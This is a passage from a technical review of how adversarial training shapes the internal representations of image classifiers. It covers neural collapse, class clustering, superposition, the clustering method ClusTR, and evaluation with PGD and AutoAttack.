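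The early layers of a standard network can therefore serve as a fairly robust classifier. When Su and colleagues labelled attacked CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class mean in an early layer, accuracy was about 40% on both training and test images. Guessing would give 10%, and the full network gets nearly all of these images wrong. The advantage disappears in later layers.

The early layers of robust networks did worse than 40%, but Su and colleagues caution that the numbers aren't directly comparable. Each network was tested on attacks computed against itself, and attacks on a robust network may have to change an image in ways that affect even its early layers. The 40% is also probably too high, because the attack aimed to change the final label. Someone who knew that the label came from an early layer could attack that layer directly, which Su and colleagues did not try.

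### New images do not collapse in the same way

All the tight clusters described so far consist of training images. Earlier research had found that standard networks do not collapse on test images, and Su and colleagues confirmed this. Robust networks were even further from collapse on test images than standard ones. Once attacked, test images no longer formed evenly spaced clusters in robust networks. Su and colleagues report that these networks labelled fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, so many of these images must lie nearer to another class.

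Long training widens this gap. Robust networks tend to overfit, which means their accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising after their accuracy on attacked test images has started to fall. The networks with the neatest clusters have trained well past the usual stopping point, so the clusters in a robust network in practical use have probably collapsed less, even for training images.

### Robust networks have more mixed neighbourhoods

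Kotyan and colleagues examined each class image by image instead of using class means. They computed the $k^*$ value of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (50 per class) in standard and robust versions of three networks, which had not trained on these images. The table gives averages over the 1,000 classes and the number of classes classified as fractured, overlapped or clustered.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean k* | Skewness | Fractured | Overlapped | Clustered |
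|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.2% | 0.12 | 4.22 | 935 | 56 | 9 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 65.3% | 0.07 | 5.62 | 975 | 20 | 5 |
| WideResNet-50, standard | 81.4% | 0.26 | 2.13 | 650 | 135 | 215 |
| WideResNet-50, robust | 69.2% | 0.11 | 4.53 | 895 | 66 | 39 |
| ViT-B, standard | 75.5% | 0.26 | 2.15 | 652 | 149 | 199 |
| ViT-B, robust | 72.9% | 0.15 | 3.98 | 823 | 83 | 94 |

The robust version has the lower average and the higher skewness in every pair. For the robust ResNet-50, an average of 0.07 means the first image from another class is typically the third or fourth nearest neighbour, compared with the sixth in the standard network. Classes do not form single clusters in either network. The robust WideResNet-50 has 39 clustered classes, compared with 215 in the standard version.

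The label "fractured" covers classes whose images hardly group at all, as well as classes that have broken into several separate groups. In an early layer of the standard ResNet-50, where images have barely begun to sort by class, all 1,000 classes count as fractured, and the average skewness is 7.00, about the highest possible for 50 values. The results for robust networks therefore show that images from different classes are more mixed, but they don't show that each class has split into separate groups.

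Part of the mixing may just reflect lower accuracy. Kotyan and colleagues note that less accurate networks tend to have lower $k^*$ values and higher skewness. A network can evidently also become about as fractured as the robust ResNet-50 without adversarial training. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, without adversarial examples, that classifies 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Its average $k^*$ of 0.06 and skewness of 5.80 are similar to those of the robust ResNet-50.

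Accuracy is a less convincing explanation for ViT-B, a vision transformer. Its robust version is only 2.7 points less accurate than the standard one, yet the skewness nearly doubles. Kotyan and colleagues suggest that greater fracturing explains why robust networks lose clean accuracy, but a simple version of this doesn't fit ViT-B, where a large change in fracturing came with a small loss of accuracy. Architecture also matters, since the robust ViT-B is slightly less fractured than the standard ResNet-50.

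ImageNet also contains many closely related classes, such as dog breeds, which $k^*$ does not distinguish from unrelated ones. Robust networks could therefore have lower $k^*$ values because they place related breeds closer together, even if their representations are well organised. The 16 everyday categories offer a partial check, because they pool all dog breeds into one class, so closeness between breeds can't explain a drop there. The average for dogs was still lower in the robust ResNet-50 than in the standard one, at 0.06 compared with 0.14. With 80 pictures per category, this means that the nearest picture of something other than a dog was about the fifth nearest neighbour instead of the eleventh. The average for elephants fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

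There were exceptions. In the robust ViT-B, cars were slightly more clustered than in the standard version, with an average of 0.62 against 0.56.

### An attack can move a class without breaking it up

Kotyan and colleagues also computed $k^*$ for images attacked with PGD. With a budget of 4/255, the robust ResNet-50 labelled 36.7% of the attacked images correctly and the standard one 0.0%. The classes in the standard network were still no worse by average skewness, which was 5.85, compared with 6.31 in the robust network. With a budget of 2/255, five classes in the standard network counted as clustered, although the network labelled every image in them wrongly.

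Cluster leaping is a natural explanation. If an attack sends most pictures of one class to the same wrong class, they can remain each other's neighbours. The pictures of cars in the 16-category set may be an example. In the standard ResNet-50, their average $k^*$ was 0.18 at an attack budget of 2/255, 0.29 at 4/255 and 0.36 at 8/255, so stronger attacks left the cars better grouped. Of the other five categories for which Kotyan and colleagues give figures, at least airplanes and bicycles had averages of no more than 0.06 at 4/255, so cars may be unusual.

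Attacked images can therefore have a high $k^*$ even if they have moved away from where their class belongs, so we have to compare them with clean images to check whether they moved.

### How far do attacks move an image?

Ismalej and colleagues made this comparison in 2026, but on a much smaller scale. Each of their 48 networks had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and trained for 50 epochs on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had standard training. The other 45 used one of three kinds of adversarial training, each with five budgets and three random starting points per budget.

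The three kinds of training used three one-step attacks, which differ in how they scale the gradient $g$:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{\ell_2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{\ell_\infty} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

Ismalej and colleagues first tested each network on the attack it was trained on. At the highest budget (32/255 for FGSM and ℓ∞), the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 17.3 points of accuracy, the FGSM-trained ones 32.6, and the ℓ2-trained ones 39.8, so the ℓ∞-trained networks looked the most robust.

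Displacement gave the opposite ranking. Averaged over all three attacks, representations moved furthest in the ℓ∞-trained networks, by 0.233 of the typical distance between clean images. Neighbour recovery was also lowest in these networks, where only 30% of attacked digits still had their own clean version among the ten nearest clean images. The FGSM-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

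The difference between the attacks explains this result. FGSM changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, unless the pixel is already black or white and can't go further. The ℓ∞ attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by $\varepsilon$, and the others by less, in proportion to their gradients. Both attacks have the same ℓ∞ budget, but at 32/255, FGSM changed each pixel by about 18 brightness levels on average and the ℓ∞ attack by about 3. The ℓ∞-trained networks were therefore both trained and tested on weaker attacks.

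When all networks face the same attack, the contradiction disappears. These are the accuracies at the highest budget:

| Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under ℓ2 | Under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| ℓ2 | 89.7% | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 91.4% | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks have the lowest accuracy of the three robust groups under every attack in the table, even, by a small margin, the one they trained on. In this comparison, ℓ∞ training helped least by both accuracy and displacement. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the choice of attack causes the reversal, and they use it to argue for reporting geometry alongside accuracy. Their result is at least as good a reason to test every network on the same attacks.

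Displacement and loss of accuracy still don't fall in proportion to each other. Under FGSM attacks at the highest budget, displacement was 0.414 in standard networks, 0.300 in ℓ∞-trained ones and 0.206 in FGSM-trained ones. Compared with standard training, ℓ∞ training cut displacement by 28% and the loss of accuracy by 16%, while FGSM training cut them by 50% and 62%.

Ismalej and colleagues compared each kind of robust network with the standard one under three attacks and five budgets, making 45 comparisons in total. The robust network's representations never moved further than the standard network's, although adversarial training sometimes helped little.

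The recovery figures need more cautious interpretation because they come from a three-dimensional M-PHATE embedding. In the embedding, the ℓ∞-trained networks recovered 84% of images attacked at a budget of 16/255 with the method used in their training, compared with 100% in the raw 64-dimensional representation. Standard networks attacked with FGSM at the same budget recovered 25% in the embedding and 87% in the raw representation. Much of the apparent loss of neighbours therefore comes from reducing the representation to three dimensions.

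FGSM training may also work less well than it appears to. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM with large perturbations could have no resistance to PGD. Ismalej and colleagues used only one-step attacks, so their FGSM-trained networks may have the same weakness, and a stronger attack might move their representations much further.

### Leaps and short steps

Su and colleagues describe images that jump from one class to another, but attacked images in the MNIST networks mostly move only a short distance. Under FGSM with a budget of 16/255, many digits changed label without leaving their neighbourhood. The standard MNIST networks labelled only 29.6% of digits correctly, yet 87% of the attacked digits still had their clean version among their ten nearest clean neighbours in the raw representation.

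The displacement measure gives a rough common scale. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, nine out of ten random pairs of images come from different classes, so the median distance between clean images is the distance between two class means. An image that moves to another class mean therefore has a displacement of about 1. The highest average that Ismalej and colleagues report for FGSM in standard networks is 0.414, less than half that value.

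The attacks are an obvious reason for the difference. Su and colleagues used ten steps of PGD, which can keep pushing an image after its label has changed, whereas a single-step attack moves it only once. The networks also differ. In a collapsed network, almost no training images lie between the clusters, so an image that changes label may tend to move far. The MNIST networks had trained briefly on few images, and the measurements used test images, many of which probably already lay near a boundary. Varying the attack and the length of training separately could show which matters more.

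Much of the apparent disagreement between Su and colleagues and Kotyan and colleagues comes from differences in data. Su and colleagues found tight clusters among training images in networks trained to convergence, while Kotyan and colleagues found mixed neighbourhoods among validation images. Kotyan and colleagues also measured the final class scores instead of the penultimate layer. In the standard ResNet-50, that choice alone raises the number of fractured classes from 837 to 935.

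Class means and nearest neighbours can also give different results for the same images. Suppose each class has a well-placed mean, but its images scatter so widely that they mix with those of a nearby class. Averaging over many images cancels the scatter, so the means can look stable under attack. But a single nearby image from another class is enough to lower an image's $k^*$ value.

Even training images may not form a single cluster in every class. Jamroż and Kurdziel studied standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2023). For each class, they fitted a statistical model that can describe the representations as any number of separate clumps. The classes fell into two distinct groups. In one, images were no closer together on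 average than in the other, but their distribution was far from a single bell-shaped cloud. Jamroż and Kurdziel infer that these classes consist of several compact, separated components.

This need not contradict collapse, which concerns the spread of a class relative to the distances between classes. A class can have a small spread by that measure and still consist of several groups. The two groups appeared only in the later stages of the networks, and not in a convolutional network without the shortcut connections that define a ResNet.

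Networks seem to be less robust on classes that are split into pieces. Jamroż and Kurdziel used randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. This gives a radius within which, with high probability, no attack can change the vote. Images from classes that appeared to be in pieces had smaller radii. They suggest that a small change can push an image out of a small piece. But these classes also contained more images that a network can label correctly only by memorising them, so the pieces may not be the cause. The study did not include adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether robust training joins the pieces.

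### Collapse leaves no room for a hierarchy

Neural collapse conflicts with the claim that related classes lie closer together. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, every pair of centred class means has the same cosine, −1/9, and the same distance. For CIFAR-10, a heatmap of the cosines or distances would have one colour off the diagonal, with no blocks for animals and vehicles.

Bai and colleagues saw such blocks in a robust ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Su and colleagues found collapse in nearly the same design, with the same dataset and budget. These results conflict over the distances between class means in the intact network. The cosines near 1 and −1 that Bai and colleagues found in linearised networks are not part of this conflict, because they describe how class scores depend on pixels.

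One way out is that the collapse is incomplete. Su and colleagues measure equal spacing by the average absolute difference between the cosines and −1/9, and a small average can hide a regular pattern. To see how much, suppose each class mean is the sum of a part of length $s$ that it shares with its superclass and a part of length $t$ of its own, with all these parts at right angles. For six animals and four vehicles, this gives:

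| s/t | Distance within superclass ÷ distance between | Animal–animal cosine | Vehicle–vehicle cosine | Animal–vehicle cosine | Average difference from −1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.95 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.41 | 0.32 |

In the middle row, the average difference is only 0.05, which would look like nearly complete collapse on a graph. Yet every pair within a superclass is about 5% closer than every pair across superclasses, and a heatmap with a narrow colour range would show this as two clear blocks. So a network that has almost collapsed could still have a weak hierarchy, but not a strong one.

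Training length could also explain why Bai and colleagues and Su and colleagues disagree. The hierarchy might be present in the middle of training and fade as the network approaches collapse, in which case both could be right about the same network at different times. TRADES networks do not collapse, so they might keep a hierarchy to the end.

The hierarchy could also come from mistakes on test images. Suppose the training means are equidistant, but 15% of test cats are mapped to the dog mean and 15% of test dogs to the cat mean. The distance between the cat and dog test means is then 0.70 times the distance between their training means, while the distance from the cat test mean to the truck mean falls to 0.93 times its training value. The ratio of these distances is 0.75, which would look like a marked hierarchy. With 5% of each class confused instead of 15%, the ratio would be 0.92. A robust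 network makes more mistakes on clean images than a standard one, so its test means could look more hierarchical even if both networks had equidistant training means.

An experiment that needs fairly little compute could settle the matter. Researchers could train standard, robust and TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, saving them at regular intervals. For each saved network, they would compute the 45 distances between class means and divide the average of the 21 distances within superclasses (animals and vehicles) by the average of the 24 between them. They would do this separately for training images, test images, and test images that the network labels correctly. Comparing this ratio with the ratios for all 210 ways of splitting the ten classes into groups of six and four would show whether the division into animals and vehicles is special. Repeating the training from several random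 starting points would show whether the pattern is stable.

If the ratio for training images rises to 1 during training, collapse erases the hierarchy among those images. If the ratio stays below 1 for correctly classified test images, the network still places test images of animals nearer to other animals, and classification errors alone can't explain the blocks. If it is below 1 only when misclassified images are included, the blocks reflect which classes the network confuses.

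## What causes the structure, and does imposing it make a network robust?

Adversarial training seems to change representations mainly by making a network stop using features that an attacker can easily reverse. Researchers have described the change as a loss of non-robust features, of information about the input, or of overlap between features, and these descriptions are largely compatible. They would explain why related classes lie close together only if the distinctions between those classes were also the easiest to attack, which is plausible but largely untested. The evidence that training a network to form clusters makes it robust comes mostly from tests with weak attacks.

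### What an attack does to a linear classifier

Suppose an input consists of many features, and its label $y$ is either +1 or −1. Feature $x_i$ equals $y\eta_i$ plus zero-mean noise, so $\eta_i$ measures how strongly the feature indicates the label. A linear classifier with weights $w_i$ predicts the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The margin, $y\sum_i w_i x_i$, is positive when the prediction is right.

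An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, which costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_i|$ per feature. If all the weights have the right sign, the average worst-case margin is

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,(\eta_i - \varepsilon).$$

Under attack, features stronger than $\varepsilon$ still add to the margin but weaker ones subtract from it, so training on worst-case inputs should set the weights of the weaker features to zero.

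This lowers accuracy on clean inputs, because many weak features can be informative together. Suppose one feature has strength 0.1, a hundred others have strength 0.01, and all have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier for clean inputs weights each feature by its strength and is right 92% of the time, but an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ cuts this to 18%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 84% of the time on clean inputs and 76% under attack. Real networks show the same tradeoff after adversarial training.

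The sharp cut-off is specific to the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) cites a result by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training of a linear classifier can amount to penalising this length. Such a penalty shrinks all the weights together, so in the example above, the best weights would stay proportional to the features' strengths and the classifier would drop no features. The margin argument therefore applies more directly to the CIFAR-10 networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets than to the ImageNet networks trained with ℓ2 budgets.

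### How dropped features could produce blocks

Bai and colleagues found blocks of similar class directions in linearised robust networks. These blocks would appear if adversarial training removed features that separate related classes but kept those that separate superclasses.

To see how, give each class a weight vector with two parts at right angles. One part has length $s$ and is shared by the whole superclass, and the other has length $t$ and belongs to that class alone. The cosine between two related classes is then

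$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $t = 2$, the cosine between cat and dog is 0.2, so they look almost unrelated. If adversarial training shrinks $t$ to 0.5 and leaves $s$ alone, the cosine rises to 0.8. If there are two superclasses whose shared parts point in opposite directions, the same change moves the cosine between cat and truck from −0.2 to −0.8.

The cosines near 1 and −1 that Bai and colleagues report correspond to a $t$ close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with $t = 0$ that always got the superclass right would have to guess among six animals or four vehicles, so its accuracy would be 20%. Their purely linear network, with 29.2% clean accuracy, may not have been far from this state.

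The explanation assumes that fine distinctions are more fragile than coarse ones. Suppose the pattern that separates animals from vehicles changes pixel values by 0.05 on average, and the pattern that separates cats from dogs changes them by 0.02. A linear classifier trained with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, should keep the first pattern and drop the second. Nobody seems to have measured the strength of these patterns for real classes.

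Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared classifiers on tasks with the same number of classes but different geometry. Robustness rose with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them, measured on the images themselves. Robustness was lowest for classes defined by style, higher for classes defined by content, and highest for artificial classes that each covered a separate band of brightness. Cats and dogs probably have a lower ratio than animals and vehicles. But these were separate tasks, so a comparison of coarse and fine distinctions within one network would be more convincing. Attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks mostly make them confuse related classes, as the assumption predicts.

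Abreu and colleagues found that fewer of robust networks' mistakes on CIFAR-100 stayed within the right superclass. More should have if these networks lost mainly fine distinctions. Fine distinctions can also be visually obvious. Terzi and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 features tied the colour green to the class frog, and a large patch of green is hard to remove within a small perturbation budget even though it separates one animal from the others. If the strength of a visual difference determines whether a network keeps it, that would explain why the grouping seems to follow appearance more than meaning.

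### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

In the linear example, the weak features are informative even though an attacker can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the same is true of some features that image classifiers use. Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises their account as saying that standard networks rely partly on non-robust features, which predict the label on clean images but not after a small perturbation.

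One of their experiments used images with wrong labels. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, but a new network trained on it learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The new network could only have learned this if the alterations contained patterns that really are associated with cats.

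The linear example behaves the same way. Suppose we attack every input and then swap its label. Relative to the new labels, the strong feature averages −0.07 and each weak one averages +0.02. A classifier fitted to these data gives the strong feature a negative weight, but it still labels 73% of clean inputs correctly because the hundred weak features together outweigh the strong one.

This account fits the inversion results of Engstrom and colleagues well. If a robust network relies on features that survive small perturbations, changing its representation should require visible changes to the input. The account explains class hierarchy less well, since a non-robust feature could separate cats from dogs or cats from trucks.

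### Less information about the input

Engstrom and colleagues could reconstruct recognisable images from robust representations, even though a network that has given up many features should contain less information about its input. Terzi and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing the information in a representation from the information the classifier uses.

They start from how sensitive the representation is to small changes in the input. A matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$ describes this sensitivity in $n$ independent directions, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For a small change of length $\varepsilon$, the effect on the representation is approximately

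$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1 \quad\text{in the worst direction, and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\sum_i \lambda_i \quad\text{in a random one.}$$

Adversarial training penalises a network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, while training with random noise penalises its average sensitivity across all directions. If a CIFAR-10 network were sensitive in only one of its 3,072 input directions, random noise would have on average 1/3,072 of the effect of an attack of the same length. This may be why training with random perturbations did not make metamers more recognisable in Feather and colleagues' study.

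Terzi and colleagues then add random noise to the network's weights, with more noise on weights that matter less for the task. They define effective information as the information about the image that remains in the representation after this noise is added. Their derivation shows that lower sensitivity means less effective information. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger training budgets also reduced the information the weights held about the task. Details of an image can thus remain in the representation, where a long search can recover them, even though the classifier makes little use of them.

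If the details remain, they should help with other tasks. Terzi and colleagues trained new linear readouts on frozen networks and found that robust representations transferred better than standard ones when the new task differed enough from the original. The advantage grew with the distance between the tasks.

The derivation holds only for small perturbations, and it treats the randomness of training as normally distributed noise. It also covers only how much information a network uses, not how that information is arranged. Two networks could use equally little information about an image, yet one could place cats near dogs while the other placed them near cars.

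### Fewer overlapping features

A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles. It can still represent 100 features if their directions overlap slightly and few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference between features. If the directions of two features have an inner product of 0.1, activating one by 0.05 shifts the reading of the other by 0.005. That hardly matters, but an attacker who activates a hundred such features by that amount at once shifts the reading by 0.5.

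In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that a small artificial network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks closely tracked the number of features it represented per dimension. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition could be the main cause.

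Gorton and Lewis used a network that compresses 100 features into 20 activations and then tries to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since overlap causes less reconstruction error when features are rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount. Training the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so superposition doesn't explain the whole effect, even in this simple network.

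Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each set of activations from a few features in a large dictionary. For a given number of active features, the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But robust activations might also vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

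Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also fitted sparse autoencoders, then calculated the share $p_i$ of total activation that each feature accounts for and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

The number of effective features, $F$, is 4 when four features have equal shares, but about 2.6 when one has 70% and the others have 10% each. Superposition is $F$ divided by the number of activations. Across several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training could increase $F$ while making the network more robust if the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but it reduced $F$ if the task was complex or capacity was limited.

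So a network can become robust without reducing superposition. Gorton and Lewis's results may still hold for the networks they studied, since representing 100 features with 20 activations and classifying ImageNet with a ResNet-18 both leave little spare capacity.

In an August 2026 paper, Elimadi tested which features a robust network drops, using the same artificial network but with 30 strong features (scaled by 6.0) and 70 weak ones (scaled by 0.2). After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels, while the standard network had kept all 100 at two of them. A network that keeps fewer features has less superposition.

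The result is clean partly because of the experiment's setup. Elimadi chose levels of sparsity at which robust networks drop more features than standard ones. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, which is roughly 0.9 at the highest sparsity, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Ignoring the weak features also adds little to the loss, because the loss is squared error and a feature 30 times smaller contributes 900 times less to it. The network has no classes, so "non-robust" here just means weak. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting is far from image classification. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove weak features selectively, but not that the features separating related classes are the weak ones.

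### Do fewer features mean a simpler computation?

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) tested whether a network that represents fewer features also works in a simpler way. Elimadi took two copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained them further on the same billion tokens of text, one normally and one with attacks on the numerical vectors that represent words.

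The test task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Both copies were right more than 99% of the time. The robust copy had 1,196 active sparse-autoencoder features at the relevant positions, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard copy.

Elimadi then looked for circuits, sets of connections that are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The method keeps the most important connections and replaces the values passing through the others with values from a sentence with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that remains after this replacement. The full model has 32,491 connections.

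| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, standard | Connections needed, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed far fewer connections to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, but more for a rough approximation. The search covered only a coarse series of circuit sizes, so the ties and ratios are approximate. Every robust model that passed the checks showed the advantage at high faithfulness, by a factor of two to eight, and so did a pair trained on a different body of text. The number of active features is therefore a poor guide to circuit size unless one also specifies how faithful the circuit must be. The experiment did not test whether related meanings lie close together.

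### Training for clusters without attacks

If robust networks form clusters, training a network to form clusters might make it robust. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020) proposed a method based on this idea, ClusTR, in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*. They describe the clusters as semantic, but this only means that images with the same label lie together. The method does nothing to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, near each other.

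The theoretical case starts from a classifier that chooses the nearest of two class means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Let $L$ be the most that a change of length 1 in the input can move the representation. An image $x$ assigned to the first class keeps its label under any change shorter than

$$r = \frac{\|R(x)-\mu_2\|_2^2 - \|R(x)-\mu_1\|_2^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|_2}.$$

The guaranteed radius $r$ is the distance from the image's representation to the boundary, divided by $L$. If the representation is exactly at the cat mean, 2 units from the dog mean, it is 1 unit from the boundary, so $r = 1/L$. The guarantee then covers any change to the image shorter than 1 if $L$ is 1, but only changes shorter than 0.01 if $L$ is 100.

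The clustering loss in ClusTR increases the numerator by pulling images towards their own cluster and away from those of other classes, but it does not control $L$. A network can therefore form excellent clusters and remain easy to attack, as the collapsed standard networks of Su and colleagues did. *CÆNL* (2026) draws the same conclusion from that study and treats robustness separately from the compactness of clean representations.

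ClusTR first trains a network normally, then removes the readout and continues with the clustering loss, using two clusters per class. The label depends on the distances to the clusters. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clustering loss from the start | 83.14% | 23.71% | 22.54% |
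| ClusTR | 87.34% | 49.04% | 47.76% |
| Free adversarial training | 85.96% | 46.33% | 46.19% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |
| One-step TRADES | 81.07% | 44.18% | 43.42% |
| ClusTR with one-step TRADES | 91.03% | 74.44% | 74.04% |

The ClusTR paper's claim of "up to 4%" more robustness than adversarial training is based on SVHN and a comparison with free adversarial training, a variant that takes less compute. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was 2.7 points against 20 steps of PGD and 1.6 points against 100. TRADES was 7.6 points better than ClusTR on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 points better on SVHN. ClusTR may have been at a disadvantage, because it used a ResNet-18, while the figures for the other two methods seem to come from a much larger network.

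Ordinary training beforehand doubles the accuracy under attack, from 23.71% to 49.04%, when the clustering loss is the same. This is also odd, because if the clusters themselves provided the robustness, the starting point should matter less, unless it leads to much better clusters.

### Did the gains survive stronger attacks?

PGD can overestimate robustness if a defence makes gradients uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD evaluation, describes such a defence as hiding its weaknesses from the attacker without removing them. ClusTR may be prone to gradient masking because its probabilities depend on squared distances divided by the spread of the clusters. Very tight clusters push these probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes the loss nearly flat and leaves PGD little gradient to follow.

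Alfarra and colleagues ran one adaptive attack, which directly increased the clustering loss. It reduced the accuracy of ClusTR with one-step TRADES from 74.04% to 66.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.75% to 78.79% on SVHN. They do not report results for this attack on ClusTR alone, or for AutoAttack on either version. They claim robustness only against PGD.

Even 66.52% looks too high. The CIFAR-10 models ranked 11th and 12th on RobustBench have 66.56% and 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both are very large networks, and one used 100 million additional synthetic images. A ResNet-18 trained with one-step attacks and no extra data would be a remarkable exception if it matched them.

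AutoAttack exists because results like this often don't hold up. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced it, the measured accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. One of its four attacks uses no gradients at all, so masking them gives no protection against it. The list that Croce and Hein (2020) published with *AutoAttack* does not include ClusTR, but it does include other methods for CIFAR-10:

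| Method | Reported accuracy under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Free adversarial training | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Mao and colleagues (2019) | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | 32.32% | 0.28% |

The last two methods both shape the clusters. Mustafa and colleagues train a network to keep its classes far apart in the hidden layers, and AutoAttack removed almost all of the reported robustness. Mao and colleagues combine adversarial training with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, and most of their reported robustness survived. The robustness reported for ClusTR alone could mostly disappear or mostly survive, and one evaluation with AutoAttack and an attack on the distances between clusters would probably be enough to tell.

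### Shaping the geometry layer by layer

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the geometry of every hidden layer, using ideas from statistical physics. The work first appeared in 2025. They train one layer at a time and freeze it before starting the next. Each layer has its own loss:

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta\,L_{\text{CE}}$$

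Here $d_F$ and $d_B$ are squared distances between images of different classes and of the same class, and $\alpha$ is the desired ratio. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is an ordinary classification loss, computed with a temporary random readout.

The target ratio is only slightly above 1, for example 1.1. If the ratio refers to average squared distances, the typical distance between two class means is less than half that between an image and its own class mean. This is far from neural collapse, in which the ratio grows without limit, so the method doesn't impose tight clusters. As Ren and colleagues point out, it doesn't impose a hierarchy either.

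Ren and colleagues' main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Under FGSM and random noise, accuracy fell more slowly than in a network with ordinary training, and the deeper layers were more robust than the earlier ones. But a network can resist FGSM and still fail against PGD. The main results include neither PGD nor AutoAttack, so the claim of robustness to white-box attacks needs stronger tests.

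Researchers also disagree about which geometry to impose. *CCAR* (2026) penalises the evenly spaced layout of neural collapse and pushes the network towards separate blocks of dimensions. The theory is that the nearly empty regions between these blocks absorb perturbations. ClusTR favours compact clusters, while Ren and colleagues allow loose ones.

### Adding structure to adversarial training

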